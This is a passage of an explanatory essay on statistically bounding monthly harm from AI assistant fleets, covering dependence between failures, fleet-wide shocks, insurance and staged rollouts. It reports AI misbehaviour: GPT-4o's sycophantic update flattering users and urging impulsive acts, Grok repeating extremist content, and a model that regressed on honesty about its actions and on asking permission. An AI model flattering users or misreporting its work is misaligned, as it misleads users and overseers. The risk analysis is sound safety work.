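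For a user with ten chats, the cap is 10 units, the expected harm is 0.0001 units and the variance is at most 0.001. For 990,000 such users, V is 990 instead of 99, and c* is 10 instead of 1. At 99% confidence, Bennett's inequality gives an excess of 110 units, compared with 32 for independent chats. Adding the expected total of 99 units gives a limit of 209 units on total harm. If each user's chats always failed together, the 99th percentile of total harm would be 180 units.

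An operator that knows more about the dependence can lower this limit. For example, if it can show that the correlation between a user's chats is at most 0.1, it can bound the variance by 99 × 1.9, or about 188. The cap stays at 10, because all ten chats could still fail, but the excess falls to about 55 units.

Real users differ greatly in how much they use a system, so Barlow and Sherlock's bound with individual caps is useful here. In the earlier mix of 900,000 users with 10 chats each and 9,000 users with 100 each, V is 1,800 and c* is 100 if we assume nothing about correlation. Bennett's inequality then gives an excess of 245 units, and B₁ gives 217.

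To forecast next month's harm, the operator also needs to know how many interactions each user will have. That number may depend on failures, for example if a user starts chatting far more after the assistant confirms their delusion. If the operator enforces a limit on monthly use, it can calculate both the cap and the expected harm for each user as if the user reached that limit. The operator must also recognise when several accounts belong to the same person or company. A company that runs 10,000 agent tasks from one template would be a single item with a cap of 100,000 units, which would make the bound very loose.

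### Linking the interactions that may depend on each other

Groups can overlap. Two users may copy the same prompt from a website, and each may also share other prompts with other people. Merging everyone connected through such a chain could put most of the fleet into one group.

A *dependency graph* describes this situation without merging users. Each interaction is a point, and a line joins two interactions that may depend on each other. Each interaction must be independent of all the interactions not joined to it, taken together. Janson (2002), in *Large deviations for sums of partly dependent random variables*, extended Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities to such graphs by dividing the total into sums of independent items.

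The graph's *fractional chromatic number*, χ*, determines how much dependence weakens the bound. *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (Paulin, 2012) defines it as the smallest number k for which some method of randomly choosing points with no lines between them selects every point with probability at least 1/k. If the interactions form separate groups of size m, with every pair within a group linked, the method can pick one interaction from each group at random, so χ* is m. If the groups differ in size, χ* is the size of the largest. If all interactions are independent, χ* is 1.

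Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2018), in *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds*, prove a Bennett-type version. In the notation used here, it is

P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(V/(χ*c*²)) · h(c*t/V)),

where V and c* again refer to single interactions, not to users. The only change from Bennett's inequality is that χ* divides the exponent. Janson's original version has 4c*t/(5V) inside h, which makes the excess 25% larger.

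The proof is easiest to follow for users with ten chats each. Number each user's chats from 1 to 10, and put all the chats numbered 1 in one set, all those numbered 2 in another, and so on. The chats within each set are independent because they come from different users. If S₁ to S₁₀ are the totals of the ten sets, each minus its expected value, Hölder's inequality gives

E[e^(λS)] ≤ (E[e^(10λS₁)] × … × E[e^(10λS₁₀)])^(1/10).

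Bennett's argument then applies to each set, with 10λ in place of λ. Choosing the best λ leaves the usual exponent divided by 10.

The next table compares this bound with the one from grouping by user for the 9.9 million chats. It gives the excess over the expected 99 units at 99% confidence.

| Dependence between chats | Each user as one item | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chats per user, any correlation | 110 | 110 |
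| 10 chats per user, correlation at most 0.1 | 55 | 110 |
| 900,000 users with 10 chats, 9,000 with 100 | 217 | 432 |

The two methods give the same result in the first row because they allow for the same worst case. Hölder's inequality is exact when the ten sets always have identical totals, which happens if each user's chats all fail together. In the second row, the graph bound can't account for the low correlation, because a line in the graph means only that two chats may be dependent. Janson warns that the method is wasteful for this reason when dependence is weak. In the third row, the graph bound divides the whole exponent by 100, although most users have only ten chats.

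The graph is worth using when groups overlap. Suppose every user has 10 chats and each prompt appears in 50 chats from different users. If a chat may depend on others with the same user or the same prompt, it has lines to 9 + 49 = 58 others. Janson shows that χ* is at most one more than the largest number of lines at any point, so here it is at most 59. The excess is then at most 311 units, while grouping might have to treat nearly all the chats as one item.

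The graph becomes useless if the operator can't rule out dependence between any two interactions. Zhang (2021), in *When Janson meets McDiarmid*, notes that a graph with a line between every pair is valid for any set of random variables. With that graph, χ* is 9.9 million, and the excess for the example is about 4.67 million units, nearly half of the chats' exposure. Markov's inequality, which doesn't require independence, limits total harm to 9,900 units.

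Newer results do little to change this. Zhang improves Janson's version of Hoeffding's inequality, but that version ignores the variance, so it is very loose for rare failures. *Sharper Concentration Inequalities for Multi-Graph Dependent Variables* (Shao and Wu, 2025) extends a Bennett-type bound to data from several learning tasks, each with its own graph. Its general bound still contains the factor of 4/5 that Pelekis and colleagues removed for simple sums.

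The graph bound also applies only when total harm is a sum of separate harms. In Paulin's example with pairs of coins, one hidden coin decides whether the two coins in every pair match or differ. Each visible coin is independent of all the coins outside its pair, so the graph needs lines only within pairs, yet either every pair matches or none does. An operator could face a similar problem if harm came from combinations of interactions, such as two harmless-looking answers that together complete dangerous instructions.

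### Following the interactions in order

Freedman's inequality, from 1975, applies to interactions in order of time and requires neither groups nor a graph. Each interaction has an expected harm given everything that happened before it. Subtracting this conditional expectation from the actual harm leaves a difference that averages zero whatever the history. The running total of these differences, Sₖ after k interactions, is a *martingale*, like a player's winnings in a fair game.

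Let Wₖ be the sum of the first k conditional variances, and suppose that no interaction's harm can exceed its conditional expectation by more than c*. Freedman's inequality, which Fan, Grama and Liu (2014), in *Martingale inequalities of type Dzhaparidze and van Zanten*, state in an equivalent form, is

P(Sₖ ≥ t and Wₖ ≤ v for some k) ≤ exp(−(v/c*²) · h(c*t/v)).

This is Bennett's bound with a chosen level v in place of V. Bennett's proof uses independence to separate the factors, while Freedman's bounds them one at a time, each given the history so far. Freedman's bound also covers every moment in the sequence at once, so the operator can check the running total throughout the month. As *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales* (2011) explains, the bound falls off like a normal distribution for small excesses and like a Poisson distribution for large ones.

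Suppose that no chat has a failure probability above 2 in 100,000, whatever happened in earlier chats. The conditional expectations for 9.9 million chats then add up to at most 198 units, and so do the conditional variances. With v = 198, the excess at 99% confidence is 44 units, which gives a limit of 242 units on total harm. The operator has to add the 44 units to the 198-unit limit on the conditional expectations, because a failure early in the month may change the expected harm from later chats.

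The operator also has to choose v in advance, and can't replace it at the end of the month with the variance that the sequence turned out to have. Janz (2026), in *Self-normalised Bennett inequalities for Hilbert-valued martingales*, proves a version that allows the observed variance to be used, provided that no step is larger than 1 in either direction, but this bound is looser. If the operator tunes it for a variance of 198 and the variance turns out to be exactly that, the excess is about 65 units instead of 44.

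Justifying the limit on each conditional failure probability is the hard part. If failures in a user's chats have a correlation of 0.1, one failure raises the probability of failure in the next chat to about 10%, 5,000 times the limit in the example. The operator could restore the limit by suspending the account or switching the user to a more cautious model, but only if it detects the failure before the user's next chat.

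## Failures that strike the whole fleet at once

Grouping by user or using a dependency graph helps little against a *common shock*, a single cause that raises the failure probability of many interactions at once. A faulty model update is the most obvious example. An operator can have the same effect by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Shocks can also come from outside, as when someone posts a wording that gets past the model's safeguards and thousands of people try it the same evening. A news event can also change what users ask about, and a weakness that used to affect a handful of conversations then suddenly affects a large share of them.

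### Two faulty updates

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

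The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is a rough upper limit on the number of people the update reached, because some of them would not have used GPT-4o during those days.

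The second case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code around the chatbot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, brought back old instructions on how to treat users' posts. Grok then echoed the posts it was reading, including extremist ones. It praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories in public replies. The faulty code was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot's account. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that users could still talk to Grok privately after that.

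Both cases show that one change can alter the behaviour of a whole deployed system overnight. They give much less evidence of how much such a change can raise the failure rate, since OpenAI's account gives no rates from before and after the update. The best available hint is the web-browser misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 discussed earlier, which was about 21 times as common as OpenAI's researchers had predicted.

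### A fiftyfold shock in the example fleet

Suppose the example fleet has a 2% chance each month of a shock that multiplies every failure probability by fifty throughout that month. Expected harm is 199 units in a calm month and 9,950 in a shock month. Harm in a shock month is practically certain to exceed the 99% limit of 349 units calculated under independence.

Total harm now exceeds the limit of 349 units in about 2.1% of months, roughly twice the stated maximum of 1%. When it does, it usually exceeds the limit by about 9,600 units.

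The long-run average is 0.98 × 199 + 0.02 × 9,950, or about 394 units a month, so half of all the harm occurs in 2% of the months. An operator who somehow knew this average, and raised every failure probability to match it, would still get a limit of only about 580 units by assuming independence. The missing ingredient is the variance, which the *law of total variance* splits into two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | Z)] + Var(E[S | Z]).

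S is total harm and Z is the state of the month, calm or shock. The first term is the average variance within a given kind of month. The second is the variance that comes from not knowing which kind of month it will be.

For the 9.9 million chats alone, expected harm is 99 units in a calm month and 4,950 in a shock month. If chats fail independently once the state of the month is fixed, the variance within each kind of month is almost equal to its expected harm. The first term is therefore 0.98 × 99 + 0.02 × 4,950, or about 196. The second is

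0.02 × 0.98 × (4,950 − 99)² ≈ 461,200.

The standard deviation of the chats' total harm is about 679 units. If the chats were fully independent, with the same average failure probability, it would be 14.

The correlation between any two chats is nevertheless only about 0.00024, which would be undetectable in any realistic sample of pairs. It matters because it applies to every pair in a group of 9.9 million chats. By the design effect formula, the variance of the group's total is about 2,350 times what it would be if the chats were independent.

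### Why calm months hide the shock

An audit of a calm month provides no information about the second term. Even if auditors checked all ten million interactions, they would find a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 for chats and no sign that failures cluster, because the correlation exists only between months. Checking the same user's other interactions can reveal clustering by user, but not this correlation.

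More audits per month can't fix this, so the operator needs more months. The chance of a year with no shock is about 78%. After 12 calm months, the 95% upper limit on the monthly probability of a shock is still 22%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 calm months, or almost 25 years, and by then the operator would have replaced the model many times.

A random audit still bounds the harm of the month it covers, but a calm month is a poor guide to the next.

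### One limit for each scenario

Catastrophe insurers deal with the same difficulty by separating the shared cause from the individual losses. In the flood study, the event model supplied the year's floods, and the inequality applied only to damage given those floods. The operator of an AI fleet can do this too. It lists scenarios, bounds total harm within each one, and weights the bounds by the scenarios' probabilities:

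P(S ≥ x) ≤ w₁B₁(x) + w₂B₂(x) + …

Here wⱼ is the probability of scenario j, and Bⱼ(x) is an upper limit on the probability that harm reaches x in that scenario. (These are not the three versions of Barlow and Sherlock's bound, although any of those versions can supply them.)

Independence between failures is more plausible within a scenario than across scenarios. If everyone has the same faulty model for the whole month, whether one user's chat fails depends mostly on what that user asks. Failures still cluster by user, but the operator can handle this within each scenario by treating each user as one item.

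For the example fleet, the shock scenario has an expected harm of 9,950 units and a variance of about 59,200. A calm month has a negligible chance of producing thousands of units, so the shock scenario can use the whole 1% allowance. Since the scenario has a probability of 2%, harm may exceed the limit in half of all shock months. At that level, Barlow and Sherlock's tightest version gives a limit 291 units above the expected harm, or about 10,240. The true 99% point is about 9,950, so the bound is 3% too high.

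The next table shows how the limit changes with the level of confidence.

| Confidence | Limit without shocks | Limit with a 2% monthly chance of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 311 | 323 |
| 97.9% | 332 | 398 |
| 99% | 349 | 10,240 |
| 99.9% | 399 | 10,560 |

The jump occurs at 98%, where the permitted error falls to the probability of a shock. An operator who reports only a 95% limit would correctly report 323 units, but that figure gives no information about the worst months.

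Chebyshev's inequality also holds here if the operator uses the true variance, including the shocks, and it gives a limit of about 14,050 units. Bennett's inequality would not be valid with that variance, because its proof requires independence.

The scenario limit depends heavily on the scenario's probability. If the monthly chance of a shock is 0.9%, the 99% limit is about 399 units. If it is 1.1%, the limit is about 10,060. Two experts who almost agree about the risk could give limits that differ by a factor of 25. The average harm in the worst 1% of months, known as *expected shortfall*, is much less sensitive to this probability. It would be about 9,000 units in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so it is useful to report beside the limit.

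Real shocks would also vary in size and length, so an operator would need more than two scenarios. To be cautious, it can overstate the probabilities of the bad scenarios and lower the probability of the calm one to match. Scenarios that nobody thought of remain a problem. If the operator believes their combined probability is at most 0.5%, it has to add half a percentage point to the stated error, but that belief would be hard to defend with data.

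### Who could supply the probabilities

The operator's own release history is the most relevant source, but it is short. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of them, one in five was rolled back. The one-sided 95% confidence bounds on the probability that an update is faulty are then 1% and 66%. Earlier updates may also be a poor guide to future ones, because OpenAI changed its release process after the rollback.

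University groups, such as the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, and regulators, such as the Bank of England, could also produce the catastrophe scenarios that Trout and colleagues want from risk-modelling firms. Each scenario should include a loss estimate for a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 year, as cyber insurers' scenarios do. These groups would need to know how many AI agents rely on the same model, cloud company or tool, which nobody systematically tracks.

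Gomes describes three scenarios for companies that sell AI subscriptions: a new model version that performs worse, an exploit that spreads from tool to tool, and a single fault that triggers claims under many contracts at once. There is not enough loss history to estimate how strongly such losses are correlated, so he sees no alternative to borrowing figures from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and past model releases that went wrong. These figures could give a rough idea of how often a shared system breaks, but they are less informative about how much harm a model does while it appears to work normally.

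Insurance claims may not fill the gap soon. In November 2026 the insurer Allianz Commercial warned that confirmed AI claims understate exposure because many losses are hidden in cyber, liability and directors' policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

Useful estimates may still be possible when data are sparse. Trout and colleagues note that by the 1970s, insurers of nuclear power stations were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very few accidents to learn from. They credit engineers and extensive on-site inspections. An AI operator could similarly learn from near misses, such as faulty updates caught before launch, because these are more common than public failures. But nuclear designs changed more slowly than AI models do, so what inspectors learned stayed useful for longer.

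### Why a larger fleet doesn't dilute the risk

Insurers usually benefit from size. If the example fleet's chats fail independently, the standard deviation of their total is about 7% of the mean, and a fleet a hundred times larger would reduce this to 0.7%. With the fiftyfold shock, the standard deviation is about 3.5 times the mean at either size.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this result. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in a personal capacity. They model the harm done by agent k as

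Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ.

J is a shock shared by all agents, which equals M with probability p and is otherwise zero. The number aₖ says how strongly agent k responds to it, and averages 1 across the fleet. The ξₖ are independent of one another and of the shock, with mean μ. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm in the worst 1 − τ of cases approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

provided that p is at most 1 − τ. The proof is short. By the law of large numbers, the average of the ξₖ settles down to μ. Averaging does nothing to J, because every agent has the same J. Without a shock the expected shortfall would fall all the way to μ.

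In the example fleet, M (the difference between a shock month and a calm one) is 9,751 units per ten million interactions, μ is 199 units per ten million, and p is 2%. For the worst 5% of months, the formula gives 9,751 × 0.4 + 199, or about 4,100 units per ten million interactions, compared with a long-run average of 394. The 0.4 is the fraction of those months that are shock months. A fleet a hundred times larger would have the same figure per ten million interactions.

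Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their mathematics is familiar from bank lending, where the shock is a recession. They describe their parameters as illustrative. The theorem shows that a shared shock can't be averaged away, but it gives no evidence of how likely or how large the shock is.

Compromises can also spread from agent to agent. In a large, randomly connected fleet, an outbreak stays small if each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average. If that average is 1.5, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 58% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated parts would limit an outbreak from a single starting point to about 6% of the fleet, although an attacker could start one in each part.

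In the second result, the agents share no model. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of its peers' average harm. The average harm is then μ/(1 − λ). If agents defer to one another more under stress, so that λ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, average harm doubles across the whole fleet at once. Using several different models would therefore not remove every common shock.

### Experiments on shared errors

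Several 2026 experiments measured how often AI agents make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet in a prediction market on which of two answers to a question was correct. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70. By the usual formula for effective sample size, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from 5 copies to 40 did not improve accuracy, and the market did no better than a single copy.

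Mixing model families reduced the correlation to about 0.40. Much of the similarity seems to come from training models to give the answers people prefer. In one model that could be compared before and after this training, the training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the effect because all the models learned from text that contains those misconceptions.

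Larger models from different companies also err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting errors, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation would occur even among forecasters with nothing in common, since an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

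These correlations can't be used directly in the formulas for a fleet because the agents all answered the same questions, while two users of a chatbot normally ask about different things. The errors were also frequent and harmless. The results are most relevant when many users ask the same thing, for example after a news event, because the model is then likely to give most of them the same wrong answer. The fleet's correlation could be thousands of times lower than 0.70 and still invalidate a limit that assumes independence.

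Shared behaviour can also help. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI traders and random traders bought and sold one asset. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as their share of the market grew. When they all read the same false commentary, which said the asset was worth 25–30% less than it seemed, prices moved further from the true value as their share grew. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

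In a separate test with seven models, pairs of more capable models behaved more alike in ways that the asset's mispricing did not explain. This would be worrying if it held generally, but the evidence comes from 21 pairs made from the same seven models, in one artificial task.

### What insurers are doing

Insurers worry more about correlated losses than about large ones. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that hits many customers together. Leung and colleagues examined 55 kinds of AI threat and concluded that only dependence on a few underlying models poses a really new problem for insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments.

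Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, has published exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own. By November 2026, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). But John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

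Insurers that cover AI rely partly on low policy limits, but these would not be enough alone. If an insurer sold 1,000 policies with a limit of $10 million each, one fault that affected every customer could still cost it $10 billion.

These decisions show that insurers consider the risk hard to price, but they aren't evidence that it is high. The record so far is fairly reassuring, since as of July 2026 Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss from a weakness shared by all AI agents. Companies also rebuild AI software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to harm people than asbestos did. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider.

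These are good reasons to doubt the most alarming scenarios, but they don't rule out the one in the example. A few years without a major loss are compatible with a 2% monthly chance of a shock, as the calculation for calm months showed, and some losses may have gone unrecognised under other policies. Backups protect mainly against outages. An application can switch providers automatically when a model stops responding, but it has no comparable signal when the model starts to flatter people.

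### Staged rollout and rollback

An operator has more control over a faulty update than an insurer has over a flood. It can limit how many interactions the fault reaches by releasing the update to a small share of traffic first and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. The next table gives the example fleet's expected harm for a 30-day month when a fiftyfold fault reaches different parts of the traffic.

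| Reach of the fault | Expected harm in the month |
|---|---|
| All traffic for the whole month | 9,950 |
| All traffic for five days, roughly as with GPT-4o | 1,824 |
| All traffic for 16 hours, as with Grok | 416 |
| 1% of traffic for three days | 209 |

A staged rollout is useful only if the operator notices the fault during the trial. One per cent of traffic for three days is 10,000 interactions. If auditors check 3,000 of them at random and recognise every failure, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one if the update has the fiftyfold fault, and about a 3% chance if it doesn't. A single failure is therefore a good reason to stop the rollout.

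Suppose all shocks come from updates and the operator withdraws any update that fails this audit. The monthly chance of a full shock then drops from 2% to about 0.4%, and the 99% limit falls from 10,240 units to about 360. The same number of audits, 3,000, established very little when auditors spread them over ordinary traffic. The 99.9% limit is still above 9,000 units because one faulty update in five gets through.

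The weak point is the assumption that auditors recognise the failures. The trial of OpenAI's April 2025 update measured whether people liked the answers, so its results favoured a launch. Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when other metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early, but they may use a model differently from everyone else, so a bound based on their conversations wouldn't necessarily hold for the whole fleet.

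Tests before release sometimes catch a fault. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had become worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) describes the decision, drawing on a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. The scenario calculation requires the share of faulty models that such tests catch, which can't be estimated from one cancellation.

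Nagaraj and Lee are sceptical of relying on detection. In their model of irreversible harm, the risk from the shock is proportional to g(1 − c), where g is the share of the fleet exposed to the shock and c is the strength of preventive measures. Detection doesn't appear in the formula because they assume it comes after the harm. This is right for any one interaction, since detecting that a database was deleted doesn't undo the deletion. For a fleet over a month, however, detecting the first failures can still prevent later ones. A rollback after five days protects the remaining 25 days of traffic, which in effect reduces g. The assumption fits best when all the harm happens within minutes, as it might if an attacker triggered the same flaw in thousands of agents at once.

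Staged rollout helps only with shocks that start with an update. A newly published way to bypass the safeguards works on every copy of the model immediately, and an older version may be just as vulnerable. After a news event, there may be no better version to return to. The operator therefore needs other ways to reduce exposure quickly, such as suspending high-privilege tasks or sending some topics to a more cautious model. Trout and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that would slow or isolate whole populations of agents when their behaviour becomes abnormal, much as stock exchanges halt trading. To count such a measure when calculating its limit, an operator has to estimate how quickly the measure would work, and drills provide better evidence for that estimate than plans do.
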